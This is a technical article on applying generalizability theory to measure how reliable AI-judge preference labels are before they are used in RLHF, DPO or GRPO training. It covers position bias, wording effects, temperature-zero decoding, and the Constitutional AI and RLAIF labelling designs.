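# Measuring how reliable AI feedback is before training on it

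## AI preference labels and generalizability theory

AI feedback is one language model's assessment of another's answers, which developers use to train the second model. They ask the assessing model, called the judge, which of two answers to a prompt is better, or ask it for a score. Collecting as many judgments from human annotators would be very expensive. AI feedback is reliable to the extent that the judgments would stay the same across conditions that shouldn't affect them, such as a second call with identical input, a rephrased instruction, a reversed order of answers, or a different judge. Educational testing has long studied the same problem, because an essay's mark also depends on which reader and topic the student happened to get. Generalizability theory is the part of that research that covers several such conditions at once, and it applies to judges with little change.

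### How a verdict becomes a training signal

A language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate well-written answers, but its own answers can still be unhelpful or unsafe. In the next stage, developers collect comparisons between answers and train the model to produce answers more like the preferred ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys this stage from a statistician's point of view. Comparisons are useful because many of the qualities developers want, such as tone or politeness, have no single correct answer to copy, and because picking the better of two answers is easier than writing the ideal one. A preference label records one comparison and consists of a prompt, two answers, and a mark on the preferred one. The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for the rule that gives each possible answer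 its probability.

People supplied the first preference labels. In Constitutional AI, a method that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022, the model writes two answers and an AI evaluator picks between them. Liu and colleagues cite later results in which training on AI labels matched training on human labels for summarization and dialogue, at much lower cost. AI labels replace the probability that a person prefers one answer to another with the probability that an AI judge does, and any difference between the two carries over into every later step.

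Labels can enter training by way of a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the output layer with one that returns a single number. They then fit it to the labels on the assumption that the chance of an answer winning depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(winner preferred to loser) = σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

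A gap of zero means an even chance, and a gap of 2 means about an 88% chance. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, which is usually the policy from before this stage.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. For the objective just described, reward minus penalty, the best possible policy already encodes the reward: an answer's reward equals β·log(π/π_ref), plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. Here π is the answer's probability under the policy, π_ref its probability under the reference model, and β the strength of the penalty. The shared term cancels when one subtracts the loser's reward from the winner's, which leaves a loss that applies to the policy directly:

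loss = −log σ( β·[ log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser)) ] )

Training on a preference label raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The loss doesn't account for uncertainty about the label, so it treats a wrong label like a correct one and trains the model toward the worse response.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced by Shao and colleagues in 2024, trains on fresh scores instead of stored comparisons. The policy generates a group of answers to one prompt, and a judge or other scorer rates each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each rating and, in its usual form, divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers that scored above the mean more probable and those below it less probable. The best-known applications are in mathematics, where a program can check the result,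 but a judge can provide the scores where no such check exists.

An inconsistent judge harms these training methods in different ways. A reward model is fit to all the labels together, so isolated errors tend to average out, but the model learns any consistent bias in the judge. GRPO compares only a few scores at a time. If the answers in a group are equally good, the differences among their scores are all noise, and dividing by the standard deviation scales that noise up to the size of a real difference.

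### Scores as samples

Classical test theory splits an observed score into a true score and a single error term. This is a problem when the remedy depends on the source of the error, since hiring more examiners doesn't fix a bad choice of topics. In *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam separated the error by source. They treated any observed score as one draw from a large set of scores that would have served equally well. Shavelson and Webb's review of the field, *Generalizability Theory* (1981), quotes the theory's founders' conclusion that reliability is "a question of accuracy of generalization, or generalizability". Brennan's book *Generalizability Theory* (2001) gives an extended modern treatment.

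The objects of measurement are what one wants to distinguish by their scores, such as students in a school exam, or answers or pairs of answers in AI feedback. A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the examiner, the wording of the judge's instruction, or the run (one of many calls with identical input). An object's universe score is its mean score over all combinations of conditions the investigator would accept.

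The investigator decides what counts as acceptable, and the theory has no formula for it. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on language-model judges, requires every wording to convey the same rubric and scale, so it would count a paraphrase that adds a criterion as a different instrument. The choice of wordings affects the result because paraphrases that alter the rubric inflate the error, while a set of near-copies conceals it.

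Brennan's (1992) *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* works through an invented example in which students write essays on several topics and every examiner marks every essay. Each mark is the sum of an overall mean, an effect for the student, one for the topic, one for the examiner, and the interactions among them. Because these effects are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the total variance of the marks. A generalizability study (G-study) collects marks in this way and estimates these variances, which are called variance components.

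| Variance component | Estimate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Student | .25 | Students differ in their universe scores |
| Topic | .06 | Some topics are harder for everyone |
| Examiner | .02 | Some examiners are stricter with everyone |
| Student × topic | .15 | The ranking of students changes with the topic |
| Student × examiner | .04 | The ranking changes with the examiner |
| Topic × examiner | .00 | Examiners differ in strictness on particular topics |
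| Remainder | .12 | The three-way interaction and all other error |

In this example, the choice of topic matters much more than the choice of examiner. In a study of judges, the examiner component would correspond to a judge that scores every answer harshly, and the student-by-examiner component to a judge that ranks the answers differently from the other judges.

With a single facet of n conditions, the mean square between students contains n times the student variance plus the noise, so subtracting the residual mean square and dividing by n gives an estimate of the student variance. Shavelson and Webb call estimation the theory's Achilles heel. Small samples make the estimates unstable and sometimes negative, in which case Cronbach and colleagues suggested replacing them with zero.

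### Two coefficients

A D-study (decision study) uses the components from the G-study to predict how precise a planned measurement would be. It divides each component by the number of conditions that the plan averages over. Suppose each student writes on three topics and the same two examiners mark everything. The student-by-topic component falls to .15/3 = .05, the student-by-examiner component to .04/2 = .02, and the remainder to .12/6 = .02. Their sum, .09, is the relative error variance, which measures error in a student's standing compared with other students. The absolute error variance also includes the topic and examiner components, .06/3 and .02/2, and comes to .12. It includes them because an easy topic, for example, raises everyone's mark, which misstates each student's level but does not change the ranking.

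The two reliability coefficients differ only in which error they count:

generalizability coefficient = signal / (signal + relative error) = .25 / (.25 + .09) = .74

dependability coefficient = signal / (signal + absolute error) = .25 / (.25 + .12) = .68

The signal is the variance of the universe scores. The generalizability coefficient applies when only the order of the objects matters, and the dependability coefficient applies when the level of a score matters, as with a pass mark. Keeping only the answers that an AI judge scores above 7 is a decision about level. GRPO makes a relative decision, because subtracting the group's mean removes any severity that applies equally to all its answers. The dependability coefficient also suits pairwise verdicts. The object there is the pair, and its label depends on which side of an even split the judge's preference falls on. A bias towards whichever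 answer comes first shifts every pair in the same direction, so it should count as error.

Not all authors use these names the same way, so checking a coefficient's denominator is safer than relying on its name. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, first uses "generalizability coefficient" for a ratio with item difficulty in the denominator. Brennan would call that ratio dependability. The chapter gives the standard form of the generalizability coefficient some sections later.

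Both coefficients also depend on how much the objects differ. With an error variance of .09, a signal of .25 gives a coefficient of .74. If the students were more alike and the signal were only .05, the same examiners and topics would give .36. A judge that easily separates strong models from weak ones may therefore still be unreliable in training, when it has to tell apart eight answers that one policy wrote to one prompt, because those answers differ less in quality.

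D-studies are useful because they show where extra effort would improve reliability. Shavelson and Webb report real data on 20 disaster survivors. Two interviewers saw each survivor, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. The variance between survivors was 1.84, and the survivor-by-interviewer interaction was almost as large at 1.82, whereas the survivor-by-rater interaction was only .27. One interviewer and one rater gave a generalizability coefficient of .33. Two of each, which produce four ratings per survivor, gave .56. With the same variance components, four ratings per survivor would give only about .45 if they came from one interviewer and four raters, and about .62 if they came from four interviewers and one rater.

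### Crossed or nested, random or fixed

In Brennan's crossed design, every examiner marks every student on every topic. In a nested design, each topic has its own examiners. With three topics and two examiners per topic, nesting uses six examiners instead of two, and the generalizability coefficient rises from .74 to .76 because the student-by-examiner component is averaged over six people. But data from a nested G-study cannot separate an examiner's effect from its interaction with the topic, because the examiners change whenever the topic does. Brennan therefore favours crossing everything in the G-study, which still allows a nested design to be used later.

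Nesting can also be harmful. If each answer in a GRPO group goes to a different judge, the judges' severity no longer affects all the answers equally, so it no longer cancels. Shavelson and Webb state the general result that relative and absolute error are the same when conditions are completely nested within objects.

A facet is random if the conditions in the study stand for a larger set, and fixed if they are the only ones of interest. If another investigator uses Brennan's numbers but will always keep to the same three topics, the student-by-topic component moves from error to signal. The signal grows to .30, the relative error shrinks to .04, and the coefficient rises from .74 to .88 with no change in the data. The higher figure is correct, but it applies only to those three topics. At least one facet has to be random, because fixing them all would make the error zero by definition,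 and Brennan notes that no measurement procedure is that precise.

It is not always obvious whether to treat a facet as fixed or random. Huebner, Skar and Huang, in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, analyse 419 school texts that two raters scored on eight scales, from organization to punctuation. For teaching in the pupils' mother tongue, those eight scales might reasonably count as the complete set. For writing in general they look more like a sample, because a teacher of second-language learners might well have chosen scales with far more detail on grammar. The same question arises for an AI judge's rubric and for the judge itself. A developer who always uses one judge with one wording may treat both as fixed, with runs as the only random facet. The resulting coefficient measures how consistently that judge scores across runs, so it is the wrong one for a developer who wants a policy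 whose answers other competent judges would also rate highly.

### Repeated calls and the Spearman-Brown formula

With only one facet the theory reduces to an older statistic. Let σ²(p) be the variance between answers, and σ²(e) the variance between repeated scores of the same answer. The intraclass correlation, the reliability of a single score, is

ρ = σ²(p) / (σ²(p) + σ²(e))

Averaging k scores divides σ²(e) by k and leaves σ²(p) alone. Rewriting the new ratio in terms of ρ gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

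ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Statisticians use several intraclass correlations, only some of which count differences in raters' average severity as error. The distinction doesn't matter for repeated calls to an unchanged judge, because no call should be systematically stricter than another.

*Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) reanalyses a study in which 40 people had their blood pressure read three times each in a laboratory, at home and at work. A single systolic reading had a dependability of .84 in the laboratory but only .38 at home, where readings on the same person varied far more. Reaching .79 at home took six readings, which matches the Spearman-Brown formula, 6(.38) / (1 + 5(.38)) = .79. Returns diminish as reliability rises. Brennan calculates that going from .50 to .55 takes 22% more observations, while going from .90 to .95 takes 111% more.

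The Spearman-Brown formula generally overestimates reliability when there is a second random facet. Brennan's report describes a Californian science assessment in which students did five practical tasks. With one rater, the generalizability coefficient was .70. Spearman-Brown predicts .82 for two raters, but the actual coefficient was .72. Students differed greatly in which tasks they did well, and adding a second rater for the same five tasks does not reduce the error this causes. Even an unlimited number of raters would have raised the coefficient only to .75.

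When a judge scores each answer ten times under one prompt wording, the repeats average out sampling noise, which is the variation between calls with identical input. They do not reduce error from the wording or the choice of judge. The intraclass correlation across those runs cannot reveal this error either, because an effect that is constant across runs counts as signal.

### Reliability and validity

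Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer. The verdict stays the same if the judge is called again, the instruction is rephrased, the pair is shown in the other order, or a different judge with the same habit is used. Every source of error in the study is then zero and reliability is 1, but the labels only record which answer is longer. A reliability coefficient can't be used to tell whether the stable part of a score measures what it should, which is a question of validity. The preference for length is part of the universe score, so it counts in the numerator of the coefficient. Kishore notes the perverse result that if every judge and wording rewards length, the signal variance rises and the generalizability coefficient rises with it.

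Reliability analysis can detect a bias towards the first answer if the study shows each pair in both orders. Order is then a facet, and the bias appears as variance between the two presentations. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter lists this bias among the errors that reliability analysis cannot detect, but that is true only when the order is fixed. A bias towards longer answers is harder to detect because length is a property of the answer, so changing the judging conditions does not vary it. Detecting it requires outside evidence, such as human labels or pairs in which the longer answer is clearly worse.

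In training, a stable error of this kind can do more harm than a random one, because the policy moves towards whatever earns reward. Liu and colleagues list overly verbose answers as a familiar result. The reward model scores these answers highly, but people rate them poorly. If the labels consistently favour length, more labels from the same judge only make the reward for length clearer. The main restraint left on the policy is then the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

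## Splitting one preference label into signal, order, wording and sampling noise

Brennan's breakdown of an essay mark into separate effects also works for a judge's verdict on two answers, but the coding needs some care. The judge's raw output names a position, such as "the first response is better", and the position says nothing about the answer once the order changes. So call the two answers A and B, let a coin decide which gets which letter, and keep the letters in the records, out of the judge's sight. Let Y be +1 if A wins and −1 if B wins, wherever each of them stood. The model for one verdict from one judge is then

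Y = m + s(pair) + w(pair, wording) + o·[d + g(pair)] + e

where o is +1 when A comes first and −1 when B comes first.

The first term, m, is the average of Y over all pairs. It is zero here because the coin makes both labellings equally likely, and swapping the letters would flip the sign of every verdict.

The signal is the variance of s(pair), the judge's average leaning on a pair over all acceptable wordings, both orders and unlimited repeated calls. s(pair) is near +1 when A nearly always wins and near 0 when the judge has no stable preference. Because the model covers only one judge, s also includes that judge's peculiarities. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, fits a model with extra terms for the judge and for its interactions with items and prompts.

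The term w(pair, wording) is the shift in that leaning under a given wording. A paraphrase that lists accuracy before clarity might move the judge towards A on one pair, towards B on another, and not at all on a third.

Brennan's model also includes a main effect for each topic and each examiner, meaning the effect each has on its own. Wording has no main effect when a coin flip decides which answer is named A. Such an effect would have to raise Y for every pair, which means favouring whichever answer the coin had named A, and no wording can do that. Wording can have a main effect if the letters carry information. For example, if A is always the new model's answer and the new model writes briefly, a wording that puts concision first would raise Y for almost every pair.

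The terms d and g(pair) describe the effect of order. The term d is the judge's average pull towards the first position, and it is negative if the pull is towards the second. The term g(pair) is how much the pull on this pair differs from that average. The last term, e, is sampling noise.

The model leaves out one plausible effect, which is that a wording can strengthen or weaken the judge's bias towards a position. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, estimate this effect as a separate component by running every wording in both orders and repeating each call. When they added a clause favouring the second position to a Qwen judge's instruction, its tied votes moved towards that position. The effect cancels, along with d and g, if every wording appears equally often in both orders.

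### Swapping, randomizing or fixing the order

Suppose the judge sees one pair under one wording in both orders:

A first: Y₁ = m + s + w + d + g + e₁

B first: Y₂ = m + s + w − d − g + e₂

average: (Y₁ + Y₂)/2 = m + s + w + (e₁ + e₂)/2

Averaging the two verdicts cancels both order terms exactly in every pair, whatever their size. This needs no assumption about how position affects a judge, because with only two orders, any pair of leanings is a midpoint plus or minus half the gap between them, and s and w describe the midpoint. Half the difference between the verdicts, (Y₁ − Y₂)/2, equals d + g plus noise, so the same two calls also measure the position effect.

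*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) uses the mirror image of this algebra. It codes each verdict by position, so swapping the responses changes the sign of the preference q but not of the position bias b: v_fwd = q + b and v_rev = −q + b. As a check, judges compared a response with itself, where any verdict other than a tie can only come from position.

Judging each pair in both orders costs twice as much as judging it once, so a developer may prefer to pick the order at random and call the judge once. *OSCAR* (2026) calls this balanced presentation, as opposed to swap-and-average. Across a large dataset, the position effect then favors neither source of answers, but each label still contains its own +(d + g) or −(d + g). Randomizing turns the position effect into noise with variance d² + σ²(g).

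A fixed order is worse if one source always comes first. Take a judge with d = 0.14 and two models that write equally good answers. If the first model's answers always lead, their average Y is 0.14, and they win 57% of comparisons. Collecting more labels makes the 57% more precise but doesn't remove the bias, and a policy trained on them moves towards the first model's style even though its answers are no better. Statistical adjustment afterwards can't remove the bias either. *DIAL* (2026) gives the condition for separating the order effect from the difference between candidates: the record of who came first must not be a linear combination of the columns that record which candidates met. This condition fails when one candidate always leads, because its column and the order column can't be told apart.

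Gondara and colleagues found a position effect in their own data. Judges compared all the responses to a prompt in pairs. A loop over the list of responses generated the pairs, so the first response listed always appeared first and the last always appeared second. List order had almost nothing to do with quality, so without a position effect, each response to a prompt with four responses would be selected about 25% of the time. But for these prompts, the judge Nemotron selected the first-listed response 67.5% of the time, and the judge DeepSeek selected the last-listed response 44.6% of the time. The DeepSeek selections later became training data.

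Swapping the order and averaging can erase the preference when the position effect is strong. A judge that always picks the first answer produces +1 and −1, which average to zero, so averaging removes the label along with the bias. Weaker effects shrink the preference without erasing it, as a logistic model shows. *DIAL* follows a 1977 model by Davidson and Beaver in adding an order effect to the score gap inside σ, the same function that the reward model uses. With an invented gap of 1 in favour of A and an order effect of 3, A wins 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% when it comes second. The average is 55%, though σ(1) without any order effect is 73%. The average always falls on the correct side of 50%, so it preserves the direction of the preference but understates its strength. *DIAL* therefore carries forward the estimated score gaps instead of the averaged probabilities. In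 a calculation with exact probabilities, *OSCAR* found that a model without a position term put a judge's sensitivity to quality at 0.528 when the true value was 1.

Developers can drop tied pairs or decide them by coin flip, and the choice matters a good deal. Feng and colleagues took four votes per item from a Qwen judge, two with the answers in each order. At temperature zero, 929 of these groups of votes split evenly, and in 905 of them all four votes went to whichever answer came first. Changing only the rule for ties shifted the estimated effect of a lower temperature on accuracy by 9.84 percentage points.

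### A worked D-study

The following variances are invented. They add up to 1.00, the variance of any verdict that is +1 half the time and −1 the other half.

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Signal, s | .40 |
| Pair × wording, w | .10 |
| Average order effect, d² | .02 |
| Pair × order, g | .08 |
| Sampling noise, e | .40 |

A single call with one wording and a random order has reliability .40/1.00 = .40. This is the dependability coefficient, because d counts as error. Averaging over several calls divides the wording variance by the number of wordings and the sampling noise by the number of calls. The order terms stay the same if all calls on a pair use one order, and they cancel if half the calls use each order. In the table, "one order" means that a coin flip sets the order for each pair and all calls on that pair use it.

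| Design | Wording error | Order error | Sampling noise | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 call | .10 | .10 | .40 | .40 |
| 2 calls, one wording, one order | .10 | .10 | .20 | .50 |
| 2 calls, one wording, both orders | .10 | 0 | .20 | .57 |
| 2 calls, a different wording in each order | .05 | 0 | .20 | .62 |
| 10 calls, one wording, one order | .10 | .10 | .04 | .625 |
| 10 calls, one wording, both orders | .10 | 0 | .04 | .74 |
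| 10 calls, five wordings, both orders | .02 | 0 | .04 | .87 |

Two well-chosen calls are nearly as good as ten identical ones. Even an unlimited number of identical calls could not exceed .40/.60 = .67, but ten calls spread over five wordings and both orders reach .87. The only extra work is writing the paraphrases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) likewise matches each remedy to a source of error: repeated votes for random instability, randomized positions for order effects, and prompt audits for wording.

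A developer who had only the ten identical calls could not detect the wording and order effects. These effects are constant across the calls, so the intraclass correlation counts them as signal and gives .60/.64 = .94 for the ten-call average instead of .625. The Spearman-Brown formula, starting from the single-call reliability of .40, gives .87 for ten calls regardless of how they are divided among wordings and orders.

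With four calls, one can either show two wordings in both orders or show four wordings, two in each order. Feng and colleagues prove that the second design has the smaller squared error exactly when the wording variance is larger than the wording-by-order interaction, which the model above omits. Using more wordings is therefore usually better, except with a judge whose position bias depends heavily on the phrasing.

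### The variance of a yes-or-no verdict

Sampling noise has a special form when the verdict has only two values. Let v be 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins, and let q be the chance that A wins a given pair under a given wording and order. For that pair the verdict is a coin flip with variance q(1 − q). Across pairs, the law of total variance gives

Var(v) = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]

*RAR²* (2026), which studies yes-or-no verdicts on whether an answer meets a criterion, calls the first part stable response contrast and the second judge noise. Since v = (Y + 1)/2, variances are a quarter of those on the ±1 scale. The invented judge's total variance falls from 1.00 to .25, of which .10 is sampling noise and .15 is Var(q). Var(q) includes the wording and order effects as well as the signal, because q is defined for one wording and one order.

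*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works out the case where q is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then Var(q) = 1/12 and E[q(1 − q)] = 1/6, so two-thirds of the variance in single verdicts is noise. Averaging K calls divides the noise term by K and leaves Var(q) unchanged. The stable share of the variance is then K/(K + 2), which is one-third for one call, two-thirds for four and three-quarters for six. Miller's case concerns test questions, but the arithmetic is the same for pairs.

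One call per pair cannot separate the two parts, however many pairs there are. Suppose one judge tosses a fair coin on every pair (q = .5), and a second is certain about every pair and favours A in half of them (q = 0 or 1). Single calls to either judge give half A and half B, with a variance of .25. A second call on each pair distinguishes them, because the first judge, whose variance is all noise, will contradict itself on half the pairs, while the second, whose variance includes no noise, never will. In general, two identical calls disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), so the noise is half the disagreement rate. The invented judge, with noise of .10, would change its verdict on a fifth of all pairs.

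*RAR²* makes the same point with a likelihood. With one verdict per answer, the probability of the data depends only on the average pass rate, so the data contain no information about reliability. The paper then estimates the split from repeated verdicts with a Beta-Binomial model. Software can hide the problem. In AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.generalizability* (2026), the function that estimates variance components returns a residual of zero when there are no repeats and sets a separate flag to mark it as unidentifiable. Anyone who overlooks the flag will think the judge has no sampling noise.

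Separating the other terms requires data in which wording and order vary too. Suppose every pair goes through K wordings in both orders, with R ≥ 2 calls for each combination. The analyst can then recover the terms of the model one at a time:

1. The variance among identical calls estimates σ²(e).
2. Averaging over the two orders removes d and g. The variance between wordings of the same pair is then σ²(w) + σ²(e)/2R, and subtracting the known noise leaves σ²(w).
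3. Half the difference between the orders, averaged over wordings, has mean d across pairs and variance σ²(g) + σ²(e)/2KR.
4. The variance between the pairs' overall averages is σ²(s) + σ²(w)/K + σ²(e)/2KR, and subtracting the last two terms leaves the signal.

The subtraction in the second step is easy to forget, but without it, sampling noise is counted as sensitivity to wording. Two wordings with identical effects will still produce different win counts after a few calls each. Feng and colleagues tested this by sending a Qwen judge byte-identical prompts under different hidden labels, so the true wording component was zero. With two calls per combination, the estimate was .041 without the subtraction and −.005 with it. In a comparison of two real judges, the subtraction reversed which one appeared more sensitive to wording.

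The number of wordings tested also limits the precision of the estimate. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives a design for estimating how wording affects a judge's scores and finds that three wordings give only an imprecise estimate of that effect.

### What temperature zero hides

Temperature controls how randomly a model draws each token from its probabilities. At zero the model always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, so repeated calls should agree and the sampling noise should disappear. Ayyagari (2026) found in *Pinned and Still Unstable* that some verdicts still change between identical calls. The larger problem, which would remain even if every call agreed, is that temperature zero hides how strongly a judge favours an answer. A judge that favours A with probability .51 and one that favours A with probability .99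 would both return A every time. Messing notes that greedy decoding in general gives the same output on every call even when the underlying distribution is nearly flat.

In Miller's uniform example, temperature zero rounds every q to 0 or 1. The noise term falls from 1/6 to zero and Var(q) rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total stays at 1/4 but all of it now looks stable. Rounding can also shift the average. If q is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, its mean is 2/3, but after rounding A wins 3/4 of the pairs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) likewise distinguishes averaging, which leaves the expected score unchanged, from lowering the temperature, which changes it.

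Lowering the temperature to zero can turn some of a judge's sampling noise into dependence on wording. Suppose a judge favours A with probability .73 under one wording and .27 under another. At temperature zero it always picks A under the first and always B under the second, so disagreement that was mostly between repeated calls is now entirely between wordings. Feng and colleagues saw this in a Qwen judge on 40 items with 48 wordings. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the chance that two identical calls would disagree fell from 35% to under 1%, while the corrected wording component rose from .011 to .054 and the order component from .055 to .178. The uncorrected wording estimate was .055 at both temperatures because the noise it included shrank as the wording effect grew. A Gemma judge showed the same pattern more weakly. Not all of the lost noise turned into wording or order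 effects, because when a judge leans towards the same answer under different wordings, it gives that answer under all of them at temperature zero.

There is still a reasonable case for temperature zero. If the judge answers with a single token, one greedy call gives the same label as a majority vote over unlimited sampled calls with that wording and order, and it costs much less. But it doesn't show the margin of that vote, which a developer might want in order to drop or down-weight close pairs. The margin also seems to be informative about quality. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), averaging the possible verdicts, weighted by their token probabilities, was more accurate than taking the most probable verdict in 92 of 120 cases.

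Token probabilities give q directly, without repeated calls, but only when the judge doesn't reason before giving its verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports a failed attempt to read uncertainty from judges that write out their reasoning. That reasoning already determines the verdict token, so the token's probability reveals little about how close the decision was. Greedy decoding isn't a safe substitute for a majority vote with these judges either, because, as Messing notes, a long chain of reasoning can lock in early token choices that don't represent the wider distribution of answers. In practice, estimating q for these judges takes repeated sampled calls.

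### What a linear model of binary verdicts costs

The model in this section adds up effects as if Y could take any value, although Y is always +1 or −1. As a result, σ²(e) averages over pairs with very different amounts of noise. The noise, q(1 − q), is .25 when q = .5 and about .01 when q = .99. A judge with reliability .40 on a mixed set will be less reliable on a set of close pairs, where the signal is smaller and the noise larger.

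Effects on a probability also shrink near 0% or 100%. An order effect of 1 on the log-odds scale raises a 50% chance to 73% but a 95% chance only to 98%. This difference appears in the linear model as a pair-by-order interaction, g, even if the judge's bias towards the first position is the same in log-odds for every pair.

The usual alternative is a logistic mixed model, which adds the effects on the log-odds scale and converts the sum to a probability. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, use one for the pass-or-fail results of AI agents, because approximations based on the normal distribution are especially misleading when nearly all results are passes or nearly all are failures. The logistic model still needs repeated runs to separate the highest-order interaction from the residual, whose variance the model fixes at π²/3. Hardy and colleagues had too few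 repeated runs to separate them.

Its coefficients also describe an unobserved continuous scale rather than the verdicts themselves. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials*, a paper on diabetes trials, advises against using such a coefficient directly to plan sample sizes for binary outcomes. For example, if signal makes up half the variance on the log-odds scale and verdicts are evenly split overall, two verdicts on the same pair correlate at only about .36. A developer who put .50 into the Spearman-Brown formula would underestimate how many calls are needed.

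The linear and logistic models may well lead to the same decision about where to allocate calls. Messing fitted both to results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge. Differences between questions were the largest component in both models, but the prompt terms' share was 2.7% in the linear model and 6.1% in the logistic one. The linear model's advantage is that its components refer to averages of actual verdicts, which are what a developer turns into labels. When most pairs are lopsided, it is worth fitting the logistic model as a check and converting its predictions back to probabilities before computing a reliability.

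## Answer order in RLAIF and in later judges

Two systems established training on AI labels, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues varied the instruction from label to label but described no step for swapping the order of the answers. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google used one instruction per task and judged every pair of answers in both orders.

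### Soft labels and sampled principles

Bai and colleagues took helpfulness labels from people and harmlessness labels from a language model. The model's prompt contained a conversation, two answers marked (A) and (B), and a principle for judging them, such as preferring the answer a wise and polite person would give. The prompt ended where the verdict should begin, so the probabilities of (A) and (B) as the next words measured how strongly the model favored each answer. These probabilities were rescaled to sum to 1 and used as the label, so a pair could enter training as 70% for A instead of simply as a win for A.

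Soft labels change what the reward model learns. With a target t in place of a certain winner, and Δ for the gap r(A) − r(B), the loss is

loss = −t·log σ(Δ) − (1 − t)·log σ(−Δ)

which is smallest when σ(Δ) = t. A label of 70% asks for a reward gap of 0.85, a label of 50% asks for no gap, and a hard label asks for a gap that grows without limit. Soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. When the judge reasoned first, its probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1, so Bai and colleagues clamped those labels to between 40% and 60%, which worked better than a range of 20% to 80%. A verdict clamped at 60% asks for a gap of 0.41 however certain the judge seems, so a wrong verdict does less damage.

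They also wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each label, which made the reward model more robust than a single principle did. Each label still reflects the full effect of its principle, because those effects are averaged only later, when the reward model is trained on many labels made under different principles. Some principles target specific kinds of harm, so the variation between them is not all due to wording.

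Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so any position effect added error to individual labels without favouring one model.

### Both orders, averaged

Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 models to judge Reddit post summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The judge first wrote out its reasoning at temperature zero. The researchers then took the probabilities of "1" and "2" as its verdict, repeated the procedure with the answers swapped, and averaged the two results. They estimated that a label covering both orders would cost $0.06 at GPT-4's 2023 prices, compared with $0.67 for a human label.

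"RLAIF vs. RLHF" measured the position effect by counting how often a judge chose the same position in both orders, and so preferred a different answer each time. This share is now usually called the flip rate. On summaries it was 56% for PaLM 2 XS, the smallest judge, 21% for S and 18% for L, the largest. When L flipped, it chose the first summary 94% of the time, while S chose the second 91% of the time and XS 99%.

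Agreement with human labels rose with model size, from 62.7% to 73.8% to 78.0%. Flips may account for much of that difference. If the averaged labels on flipped pairs matched the human labels half the time, agreement on the remaining pairs would be about 79%, 80% and 84%, a much narrower range. The test set contained only pairs on which human annotators were very confident, so flips are probably more common on ordinary training pairs. The best prompts for the other two tasks reached 69.1% agreement on helpfulness and 72.1% on harmlessness.

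Lee and colleagues also tried averaging over 16 sampled rationales from the judge in each order, or 32 calls per pair. Agreement on summaries fell from 78.0% to 76.2% at temperature 0.3 and to 72.8% at temperature 1. Sampling noise is an unlikely cause, because four rationales gave nearly the same results as 16. Lee and colleagues suggest that rationales sampled at a higher temperature are worse than greedy ones, in which case more samples only give a more precise estimate of a worse verdict. But they report no single-sample result at those temperatures, so the experiment doesn't show that averaging itself is harmful.

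| Facet | *Constitutional AI* | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answer order | One order per pair | Average of both orders |
| Instruction | One of 16 principles per label | One prompt per task |
| Written reasoning | None, or one text per label | One text per order |
| Judge | One model | One model |

Neither design averaged over judges, and the choice of a fixed prompt also affected the trained policy. Lee and colleagues trained one policy on labels from a basic prompt (76.1% agreement) and another on labels from a detailed prompt with reasoning (78.0%). Human evaluators preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length. That is a noticeable effect for a two-point difference in agreement, although it comes from a single pair of policies.

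They also tested a design in which the judge scores one answer at a time from 1 to 10 during training, so answer order cannot matter. With PaLM 2 XS as the judge, evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those from the pairwise method 60% of the time. The design also removed the separate reward model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of avoiding pairs.

Reading a verdict from token probabilities can create a position effect. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compared two readings of judges asked for a one-character answer: the probabilities at the first token, and the verdict the judge reached if it kept writing. On 924 pairs where the judge would have started with an explanation instead, swapping the answer order flipped the first-token reading 89.7% of the time and the written verdict 47.5% of the time. Almost all the first-token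 flips favored the answer shown first. Averaging both orders would leave many of these pairs with labels near 50%, although the judge might have reached a usable verdict by writing more. The early systems may have avoided most of this problem, since their prompts ended with cues such as "The answer is:". A developer who copies the method with a chat model should check that the model would begin its reply with a verdict.

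### Flip rates by size and release

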